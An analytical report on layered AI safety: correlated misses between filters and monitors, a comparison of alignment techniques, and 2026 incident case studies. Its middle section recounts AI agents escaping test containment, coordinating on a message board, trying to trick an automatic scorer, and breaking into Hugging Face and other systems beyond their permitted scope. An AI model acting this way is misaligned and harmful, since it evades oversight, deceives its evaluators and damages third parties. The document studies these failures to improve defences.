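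*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions by three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who gave every question a probability near 50% would have highly correlated errors even if they had little else in common. The paper also suggests that the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

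None of this research measures r for two layers of a real safety stack. But if misses become more alike as models improve, better models will protect less than their scores suggest. Suppose the filter and the monitor both improve from a 10% to a 5% miss rate while the correlation between their misses rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The share of requests that gets past both then falls by less than a quarter, from 4.6% to 3.6%.

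### Seven alignment techniques compared

Filters and monitors act on a finished model. Developers also use alignment techniques, which are ways of training or designing a model to behave as intended. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) examine whether these techniques would fail under the same conditions. They had no experimental data on this, so they used reasoning to judge whether each of seven techniques would have a non-negligible chance of failing under each of seven possible conditions.

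Two of the conditions concern AI development in general. Developers may be unwilling to accept a technique's "safety tax", meaning its added expense or lost performance, and AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. Three concern the behaviour of AI systems. A model may learn early in training to fake good behaviour, several systems may collude, or training on a narrow bad task may make a model behave badly in other areas too. In the last two, judging an answer may be no easier than producing it, and a model may apply the wrong lessons from its safety training to new situations.

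| Technique | How it works | Conditions marked as likely to defeat it | Marked unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI system rates the answers using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
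| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal patterns behind a behaviour | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | Designers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among AI helpers, and a new model learns from the combined work | 2 | 0 |

Human feedback works only if people can recognise a good answer, so Dung and Mai expect it to fail when a system is far more skilled than its raters. Collusion between AI systems doesn't threaten it, because no other AI system takes part in the rating. AI feedback doesn't need human raters, but the system giving the ratings might collude with the one being rated.

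Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit the way companies already train models. But they share five of the seven failure conditions, so Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone carries high risk. They are more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, since each is marked safe in conditions that could defeat the other. The only danger that threatens both is that safety training teaches the wrong lessons, which also threatens every other technique on the list except Scientist AI.

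They also argue that research should often favour a technique that fails differently from the others, even if it fails more often. The formula supports this, since an independent layer with a 46% miss rate adds as much protection as a correlated one with a 10% miss rate.

The individual marks are easier to dispute. Two techniques can be vulnerable to the same condition without failing in the same cases. In the earlier example, the filter and the monitor both did worse on hard requests, but the monitor still caught about half of those the filter missed. Dung and Mai do not estimate how likely each condition is or how often each technique would fail under it, so counting shared marks cannot show how much protection a second technique would add.

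The safety tax also differs from the other conditions because an expensive technique may work perfectly and still go unused. The tax is the only definite mark against Scientist AI, but it would be enough to make the technique useless in practice if companies refused to pay. Dung and Mai accept that private companies probably would refuse, and suggest publicly funded projects instead.

Some marks in the paper's table do not match the reasoning in its text. The table marks deception and collusion as not being failure conditions for iterated amplification, but the text says the technique's AI helpers may be prone to both. If the text is right, the technique has four failure conditions, not two. For Scientist AI, the table marks extreme capability as unclear, but the text calls it a failure mode. These two techniques look best in the table, so the top of the ranking is uncertain. The finding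 about the three cheap techniques is more secure, because it rests on their shared dependence on feedback and on the usual training process.

The comparison leaves out monitoring, testing and other controls on a finished model, which Dung and Mai consider promising partly because they work so differently from the techniques compared. It includes some techniques that developers may be unable to combine. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model gains its abilities and alignment in the same process, whereas companies now give a model most of its abilities first and align it afterwards. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and expect later evidence to change it.

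### Several layers or one strong barrier

Dung and Mai nevertheless favour defence in depth. They imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if the failures coincide completely, ten techniques are no better than one.

Critics of defence in depth start from the same arithmetic and argue for putting the money into one very strong barrier. They worry mainly about an intelligent attacker, who can look for the cases that every layer misses. If a filter and a monitor each miss 10% of requests and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, an attacker who tries requests at random needs 22 attempts on average, but an attacker who can work out which requests both layers miss may need only one. A highly capable attacker might get past many weak layers with little more effort than it takes to get past one.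 Extra layers also make a system more complicated, so its designers are more likely to overlook a flaw or an interaction between layers. A very small team may get more done by concentrating on one barrier.

If one barrier stopped everything, the others would be unnecessary, just as a lake manager who makes phosphorus scarce enough doesn't need to cut nitrogen.

The usual reply is that correlation reduces the gain from a second layer without eliminating it. Adding the monitor to the filter cuts the share of requests that gets through by 9 percentage points if their misses are independent, and by 5.4 points if their misses have a correlation of 0.4. The gain is zero only if the monitor misses everything the filter misses. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, one program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and both programs in a pair fail on 0.37%. The pair is still better than one program,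 although both would fail on only 0.003% of inputs if their failures were independent.

This reply is correct, but a developer with a fixed budget also has to consider what else the money could buy. At a correlation of 0.4, spending the monitor's budget on the filter would be better if it cut the filter's miss rate below 4.6%. It would do so if every halving of a miss rate cost the same. Going from no filter to a 10% miss rate takes a little over three halvings, so the price of an equally good monitor would take the filter from 10% to 1%. At constant prices, one strong barrier therefore protects better than two layers with any positive correlation.

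The cost of reducing a layer's failure rate is seldom constant. Littlewood and colleagues explain that programmers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so each later fix takes longer to find and prevents fewer failures. In some large IBM systems, a third of the known faults each appeared only about once in 5,000 years of use. If safety filters behave similarly, cutting the first layer's failure rate from 10% to 4.6% could cost more than adding a whole second layer, which would make the second layer the better purchase even though the two layers' failures are correlated.

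The value of a third layer depends on why the misses coincide. Every layer in the table misses 10% of harmful requests. Any two layers both miss 4.6%, except in the independent column. The hard requests are the ones from the earlier example, which each layer misses about half the time. In the last column, 4.3% of harmful requests get past every layer of this kind, and each layer independently misses about 6% of the rest.

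| Layers | Independent misses | Hard requests that each layer misses about half the time | A core that no layer catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 4.3% |

A developer that had measured only two layers could not tell which of the last two columns applied to its system. With hard requests, a third layer halves the remaining risk again. With a core that no layer catches, a third layer does almost nothing, and the critics are right that more layers of the same kind are a waste. The developer would then need a measure that works differently, or would need to change one layer so that it catches the core.

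Software engineers have had much the same argument. Hatton proposed in 1997 that three programs of ordinary quality would be more reliable than one excellent program for the same money, and that this advantage would grow as programs improved. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini checked the prediction of a growing advantage against two experiments. When they removed the worst programs from Knight and Leveson's data one by one, the advantage of three-program voting varied between 7-fold and 92-fold and tended to rise. In the other experiment, it ranged from about 2-fold to 64-fold and tended to be smaller when the programs were more reliable. They concluded that nobody can assume in advance that several versions of a program will be worth the cost.

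A developer who relies on one strong barrier has to know that it is strong, which is difficult. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a system must pass about 4,600 tests without a failure to give 99% confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, and ten times as many for once in 10,000. The tests must also resemble real use, which is hard to arrange when attackers keep changing their methods. Independence between barriers is no easier to prove. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare.

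This uncertainty is one reason to add a second layer. A developer that believes its filter misses 1% of harmful requests may be badly wrong, and in that case even a mediocre monitor limits the damage. The bad program in the experiment by Ron and colleagues had passed all of its first 200 tests, and voting removed nearly all of its effect.

People disagree partly because they mean different things by layering. Many safety engineers mean adding another barrier behind one that is already good, which is clearly safer if the money is available. The critics object to dividing a fixed budget among several mediocre barriers. Both can be right about the same system, especially if it faces both careless users and skilled attackers. Average miss rates matter against careless users, so a cheap second layer is probably worth having. If an attacker can search for failures the layers share, the developer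 gains most by removing those failures, whichever layer it has to change.

Airbus uses separately developed software in its A320, A330 and A340 airliners. Boeing decided against this for the 777, according to Littlewood and colleagues, because keeping the programs different would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements. An AI developer that kept its filter and monitor teams apart, in the hope that they would miss different things, would have a similar disadvantage, because neither team would learn from what the other had missed.

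## What incidents at AI developers show about the limiting measure

Several safety measures failed together at OpenAI in July 2026. Its AI agents were taking a test of hacking skill in a closed research environment when they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A rough way to look for the limiting measure in a real safety stack is to ask, for each incident like this, which measure failed, which others were in place, and whether more spending on those others would have changed the outcome.

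### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must find and use a security flaw. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test without the filters its products use to block dangerous requests, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. It relied on containment instead. Each agent had its own isolated environment with no direct internet access, and a shared internal service supplied the software the agents needed.

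Containment failed at the shared service, which let agents bypass both the isolated environments and the network controls, even though these were separate layers. Agents left messages for one another there without needing a security flaw, and they used previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet. One agent that had already escaped from its own environment tried to go online directly, but OpenAI's network controls stopped it, and it then got out through the shared service.

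About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators were from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Judging by their written reasoning, the agents mainly aimed to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

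OpenAI also had monitoring, which raised an alarm two weeks before the break-in.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5–6 | The shared service has crashed under the agents' activity. Responders find that agents had taken control of it, and rebuild it with the known gaps closed |
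| July 8 | A day after testing resumes, agents reach the internet through a different flaw |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems and download four private collections of code |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test and connect its agents with the attack |

The alert of June 27 resembles the earlier example of a filter whose flags go unread. Detection worked, but the decision to let the test run made it useless. A more sensitive monitoring tool would have changed nothing that day, but a rule to stop first and investigate afterwards might have helped. Blackman's rule describes this part of the stack well because an alert prevents harm only if someone acts on it, which makes response the limiting factor.

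In early July, OpenAI strengthened containment, the measure that had failed. It removed a shared login, blocked the flawed parts of the service and restricted the requests agents could make to it. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on July 6, but agents were online again two days later. Containment was clearly weak, yet these changes added almost no protection because the service had other flaws that were just as easy to exploit. After the break-in, OpenAI removed the service from the research environment, which eliminated all of those routes at once.

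### What other measures might have done

A better filter on ChatGPT would not have helped, because internal use is a separate route and the test ran with the filters off. OpenAI says its filters would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, but turning them on would also have spoiled the test. OpenAI would have learned less about what the models could do, and a larger safety budget would not have reduced that loss.

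OpenAI's estimates for three other measures are more encouraging.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work | Would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in |
| Using the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products | Can make agents more than 100 times less prone to attack systems outside their task |
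| Having a second model review risky actions before they happen | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run checked |

If any one of these estimates is right, OpenAI could have made the break-in much less likely without improving containment, so containment was not the only limiting measure in July. The case fits a model of protective layers in sequence better than the single-limitation rule, since strengthening any one layer might have stopped the attack.

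There are reasons to discount the estimates. OpenAI calls some of them preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that the safeguards in its products work. It also made the estimates after learning what the agents had done, and a monitor built after an incident ought to detect that incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had responded to it better than they did on June 27.

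The hundredfold figure probably also overstates the protection against agents that share what they find. Suppose each of 1,000 agents independently has a 1% chance of finding a way out. At least one will almost certainly find one, and it can tell the rest. Cutting each agent's chance a hundredfold, to 0.01%, still leaves a 9.5% chance that at least one succeeds, so the risk of an escape falls only about tenfold.

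Fixing the test might have been a cheaper remedy. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI thinks the impossible tasks, the agents' persistence and the messages from other agents together produced the attack. Removing the unsolved tasks might have prevented much of the trouble at little cost, but some may just be very hard, and a test without those would reveal less about the strongest models.

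### Other breaches

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

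The controls on what the agent could reach evidently failed. Whether other measures could have stopped it depends on which ones were running, which these facts don't show. The delay was a separate failure that kept the portal's operators from responding, and its remedy depends on when OpenAI found out. If OpenAI knew in June, Australia would have heard sooner under a duty to report promptly, but not through better monitoring. If OpenAI discovered the breach only in September, detection was the slow step. Late discovery is plausible, because after the July attack OpenAI searched millions of past runs for misbehaviour.

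In another case, the UK's AISI began an evaluation in July in which models had to break into three simulated environments. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope. According to OpenAI, two involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. AISI's instructions named the systems that were off limits, but AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters to measure the model's full ability and allowed live internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would.

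The models' willingness to follow instructions failed as a safety measure, and AISI had deliberately relaxed two other safety measures. A technical block on the forbidden systems would probably have prevented some of the events, depending on how it affected the rest of the exercise. As in July, the evaluators had accepted weaker protection in exchange for a more realistic test.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed agents that escaped test environments and hacked other systems. That description doesn't show whether the same measure limited protection at both companies.

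A company's view of what caused an incident also affects which measure it thinks is limiting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the October document in which Anthropic offered its shares to the public treats alignment problems mostly as prosaic and downplays the danger. The same escape can support spending on container repairs, if the company sees it as an ordinary engineering fault, or on alignment training, if the company sees it as evidence of what the model is inclined to do.

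### The September escape

OpenAI's containment failed again on September 20, after the company had strengthened its defences. An agent in training, working on a search task, gained limited internet access through a gap in its environment's settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks at two independent layers.

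This time, another measure caught what containment had missed.

| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| From internet access to the alert that led OpenAI to act | 11 days | 15 minutes or less |
| From that alert to stopping the work | About a day | More than two hours |
| Main effect outside OpenAI | A break-in at Hugging Face | Questions sent to a chatbot |

The alert in July came only because agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

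Better monitoring may not explain the milder outcome in September, because the two cases also differ in other ways. In July, hundreds of agents with hacking tasks were sharing their discoveries, while in September an agent was trying to look something up. That agent might have done no more damage even if nobody had noticed it for 11 days.

The September times show where the response could have been faster. Detection, decision and halt follow one another, so shortening any of them shortens the whole response. Detecting the agent after one minute instead of 15 would have saved 14 minutes. More than two hours passed between the start of the human check and the halt.

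OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research jobs. *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and is designed to stop output even if the system goes down. It works without researchers having to build a stop function into each program. Because the 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide, the system would remove nearly all of the two-hour delay in September if staff spent that time finding and shutting down the job, but almost none of it if they spent the time deciding whether to stop.

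According to OpenAI's August report, when an alert summons the safety, security and research teams, they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If that rule had covered the September alert and staff had followed it, the halt would have come after about 50 minutes.

A faster halt helps more in some incidents than in others. In July, the agents returned to the internet about three days before their first success against Hugging Face's systems. A halt at any point in those three days would have prevented the break-in, so stopping in 35 seconds would have been no better than stopping in an hour. The break-in then lasted about two days, and a halt during that time would have limited the damage.

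A targeted organisation's security can also limit the damage, even though it is not part of any AI developer's budget. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 about login details its agents had taken, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

### Has another measure taken over?

These incidents could be read as serial limitation. On this reading, containment was the limiting measure in July. OpenAI then strengthened it, and now something else, perhaps monitoring, limits protection.

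OpenAI did a good deal to strengthen containment. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that in October the company stopped letting its most advanced models use the internet during training, after a series of incidents. 日本時事新聞 describes three nested barriers around research models. One restricts what each agent can do, another separates its work from the underlying computer, and the third cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet.

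Containment still had gaps. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers, the models found ways out of hardened environments, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. A developer that finds such gaps can close them before another model uses them, so spending on containment probably still improved protection in October.

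Monitoring may nevertheless become a tighter limit. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that the most advanced models are getting harder to oversee, which would weaken monitoring even if staff and software stayed the same. In a leaf, a second factor becomes the limit when the first becomes plentiful, but in a safety stack this can also happen because the second measure gets worse.

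OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the company's plan for a model's life into three stages, each relying mainly on different measures.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff's everyday work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
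| Public release | Products for people and organisations | Alignment, filters and investigation after the event |

A stronger container adds no protection when staff are using the model outside it. Spending on containment therefore raises protection during research but does little or nothing afterwards, however weak or strong the container is. The limiting measure may differ by stage, so a company with models in all three stages may have several limiting measures at once.

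Moving a model from one stage to the next is also a risk in itself. OpenAI says that it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, but that it has to rely on alignment more once the model moves to internal use. It therefore requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move. Before internal use, it tests whether the model tries to get round restrictions and how easily staff could monitor it. If those tests miss a problem, the model gains access to the company's systems just when it is no longer contained.

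OpenAI also wants to make the supporting argument more rigorous. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes structured safety documents before any advanced model continues reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI describes making these documents full safety cases as an aspiration. A good safety case would have to explain why the container, the monitor and the people who respond to alerts won't all fail together, as they did in July.

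OpenAI made so many changes at once that they can't show whether limitation is serial. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) lists tighter network controls, fewer shared services, reduced access rights, wider logging and automated attacks on the company's own defences. OpenAI also expanded monitoring and alignment training in the same period. A factorial experiment would have tested these measures separately and in smaller combinations as well as all together. If incidents become rarer, that alone won't show which measures were worth the money.

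On balance, co-limitation seems to describe containment and monitoring in 2026 better than the strict rule does. Both had obvious room for improvement in July, and in September one caught a failure of the other. OpenAI could have gained from improving both at once. The strict rule fits better inside the monitoring system, where more alerts would have added no protection if nobody acted on them.

### What a record of incidents leaves out

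Even that judgement rests on a biased set of cases. In most public incidents, harm got past every layer on its path, so every layer appears to have failed. Suppose two companies each face 1,000 escape attempts by agents.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that get past containment | 10 | 400 |
| Of those, attempts that monitoring misses | 4 | 4 |
| Public incidents | 4 | 4 |

Company A has excellent containment and mediocre monitoring, while Company B has poor containment and excellent monitoring. Each has four recorded incidents, and both measures failed in every one. If the weaker measure is cheaper to improve, A should spend on monitoring and B on containment, but an outsider who counts failures can't tell the two companies apart.

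It would help if both companies also published near misses, the escapes that monitoring caught. A would then report 10 cases and B 400. The September incident is valuable evidence because it shows monitoring succeeding as well as containment failing. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now investigates every breach of a safeguard, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses it where it considers that possible and appropriate. Even so, most attempts that containment stopped will be missing from the record, so containment will look weaker than it is.

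METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, although the systems varied in quality and agents could disable or fool some of them. A reader who knew only about the July attack would miss this evidence that monitoring had stopped some harms.

A company with better monitoring also finds more incidents. If it searches its old records and publishes what it finds, it may appear less safe than a company that doesn't search. So a rise in reported incidents after a company expands its monitoring isn't good evidence that the expansion failed or that containment has worsened.

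The explanations given afterwards are also limited, because they can name a cause without testing it. OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that the effectiveness of the safeguards was outside the agreed scope, so the investigators didn't check OpenAI's claims that other measures would have caught the attack.

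Commenters on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to the narrow date range, to OpenAI's right to remove non-public information, and to the investigators' lack of access to the main model involved. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But without access to the model, the investigators couldn't rerun the test with one measure changed.

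METR has since asked for investigations that could come closer to a controlled test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's requests, which include running the models in similar situations, reading complete records and interviewing staff. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the agents' behaviour changes, which would test a cause of that behaviour. To test a safety measure, investigators would have to keep the model and its tasks the same and change only the measure.

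OpenAI has tried something like this with a model that misbehaved during internal use. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had taken misaligned actions, this time with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of those actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. This is better evidence that improving monitoring raises protection than a diagnosis made after the event. But OpenAI chose the situations because the model had misbehaved in them, so the replay can't show how the monitoring would handle a new kind of misbehaviour, or how often it would interrupt harmless work.

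## Money, computing power, staff and time as limits on safety work

A developer that knows which safety measure is limiting still needs the resources to strengthen it. Better monitoring, for example, takes computing power to run the monitors, engineers to build them, people to read the alerts and time to test everything before a stronger model arrives. Blackman's rule may apply to these inputs too. If the engineers are already waiting for computing power, hiring more of them won't improve monitoring, and a bigger budget helps only if it can buy the scarce input in time.

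### What money can buy quickly

Money is probably not the scarce input at the largest developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power. Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026, according to economist Li Gan's paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which draws on the company's filing for investors.

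Buying more computing power takes time. Anthropic says in a filing that it gets most of its capacity through multi-year commitments made well before the equipment comes into use, and that demand has historically exceeded supply. A safety team that needs more computing power next month therefore has to use capacity that would otherwise go to customers or to capability research, the work of making models more powerful. Whether it gets any depends more on the company's priorities than on the team's budget.

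In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, for aligning superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team doing this work in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote on leaving that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". At those times, more money for salaries would probably have achieved little.

OpenAI's pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of only the computing power the company had secured by 2023. If a company's computing power quadruples, 20% of the old amount is 5% of the new total.

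### What the published shares measure

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the best-known recent estimate, that safety work used 6% of the company's AI research compute. The estimate covers a single week, July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If about two thirds of Anthropic's computing bill went to research, safety's 6% share would be roughly $220 million a quarter.

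Anthropic considers the 6% figure conservative, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing power used to run safety classifiers, which check for misuse. Anthropic also says that safety research often needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the share doesn't measure effort.

Press reports disagree about what another figure in the same post, 12%, measures. IT之家 interprets it as the share of computing power for AI-driven research that goes to safety, while EconoTimes interprets it as the share of all research computing that goes to AI-driven research.

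The measured share of computing power that goes to safety can change a good deal with the definition used. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example of the accounts they would like companies to publish. Capability research takes 64% of all computing power, other research 4%, safeguard classifiers 4% and customers 19%, with most of the rest idle. If the "other research" is all safety work, the safety share has four different values, depending on the definition.

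| Counted as safety | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All computing power | 4% |
| Safety research | All research | 6% |
| Safety research and classifiers | All computing power | 8% |
| Safety research and classifiers | All research and classifiers | 11% |

Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err toward counting work as capability research. They want a definition for limiting such research, and a company under that limit would have a reason to relabel its work as safety. A definition suited to this purpose will make the safety share look small.

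A January 2026 count of publications gives a different impression. It covered 59 blog posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind, which a language model sorted by title. Safety's share had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. But the count missed many posts that Anthropic puts on a separate alignment site, and Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has little to do with language models. Companies also keep much of their capability research secret, so safety's share of publications can rise just because a company publishes less of that research.

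Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, writes that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which suggests a few hundred, though Olson calls the estimate rough. Any such count depends on whether it includes people such as the engineers who maintain the isolated environments where agents are tested. OpenAI's containment depended on such people in July, whatever their job titles.

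In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan's paper. That third is a share of money and Anthropic's 6% is a share of computing power, so the two are not directly comparable. Even comparable figures would show only how much a company puts into safety, not the marginal return on adding more.

### A model of computing power for safety

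Gan uses a model to estimate that return. It covers one developer's progress from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The developer's computing power doubles every six months. At the start, 50% of it goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Gan assumes a 75% probability that humans permanently lose control over AI if the developer keeps to this split. That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also tries 25%.

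Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and the risk at any moment is multiplied by e^(−S). If s is the share of computing power given to safety research, each month adds

0.086 × (½ + ½√(s/5%))

to S. At the usual 5%, the bracket equals 1, and a month's work cuts all later risk by about 8%. The first half of the bracket is learning that needs no dedicated computing power, such as what staff learn from models already in use. Because of this, and because the other half has diminishing returns, doubling the safety share speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Nearly tripling it, to 14.77%, speeds up learning by 36%.

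If the extra computing power for safety work comes from what customers use, they get less service, but each new capability still arrives on schedule. If it comes from capability research, progress slows. Safety knowledge then has more time to grow before each dangerous level of capability, but the developer also spends longer at each level, where a model in use has more chances to do harm. Customers also wait longer for better models.

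Gan limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received over the 18 months. A constant safety share of 14.77% reaches that limit and gives the 57.68% probability of catastrophe mentioned earlier. A better schedule starts with more than a third of all computing power in safety research and returns to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. It lowers the probability to 51% with the same total loss to customers. If the probability is 25% to begin with, the schedule lowers it to 14%. Knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, and customers give up less at the start because the models are weaker and there is less computing power to share.

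Whether a developer should take computing power for safety work from customers or from capability research depends on how it divides its computing power now. With Gan's starting split, it should take from customers, provided they can use the computing power that becomes free once capability research ends. If capability research uses more than about 64% of the total, the developer should slow that research instead. Anthropic's paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should take from capability research. But the other 73% or more includes free users and the staff's own use, so the research share could be below 64%.

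The results also depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan set this productivity at 0.086 so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability from 75% to 40%, again following the AI Futures Project's judgement. If the true productivity is less than 16.3% of that figure, the harm from the extra months of exposure caused by slower progress outweighs the benefit of the extra months of learning, and taking computing power from customers reduces the risk more than taking it from capability research. If safety research were entirely unproductive, moving computing power to it from capability research would raise the risk.

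The model's main weakness on the question of what limits safety work is that it assumes an answer. Its formula makes both time and computing power useful at every level, so the two are co-limiting from the start, and it leaves out staff. If a safety team already had as much computing power as its researchers could use, giving it more would teach it nothing, and the fall from 75% to 51% would disappear.

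### Time

Some safety work can't go faster however much a developer spends. For example, observing how a model behaves over three months of use takes three months. When capabilities advance faster, they get further during those three months, so time can become the limiting input even if the safety budget stays the same.

Safety staff may already have less time to prepare for each new level of AI capability. METR estimates that capability at Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). At double speed, staff have half as long to prepare. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic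 in October 2026*, 2026).

Several proposals for "pacing" AI development would give safety research more time. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. As a rough guide to the effect, Gan's equations imply that a complete pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share, would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 69% if it lasted two months and to about 66% if it lasted three. Amodei's wait is weaker than a pause because staff could continue capability research with the older model, but a developer might have to wait again before using each much stronger model. If safety research is only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, three months of it would cut later risk by less than 3%.

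In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that 1,134 people had signed when the letter appeared, that the number later passed 1,300, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Developing those tools would make a slowdown possible but would not by itself give safety teams more time.

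Larsen and Dean propose slowing AI development by capping the share of computing power that goes to capability research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. In their example, non-capability research rises from 4% of computing power to 11%, and customers' share rises from 19% to 51%. The cap would ease shortages of both time and computing power, which matters if the two limit safety research together. Larsen and Dean still think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

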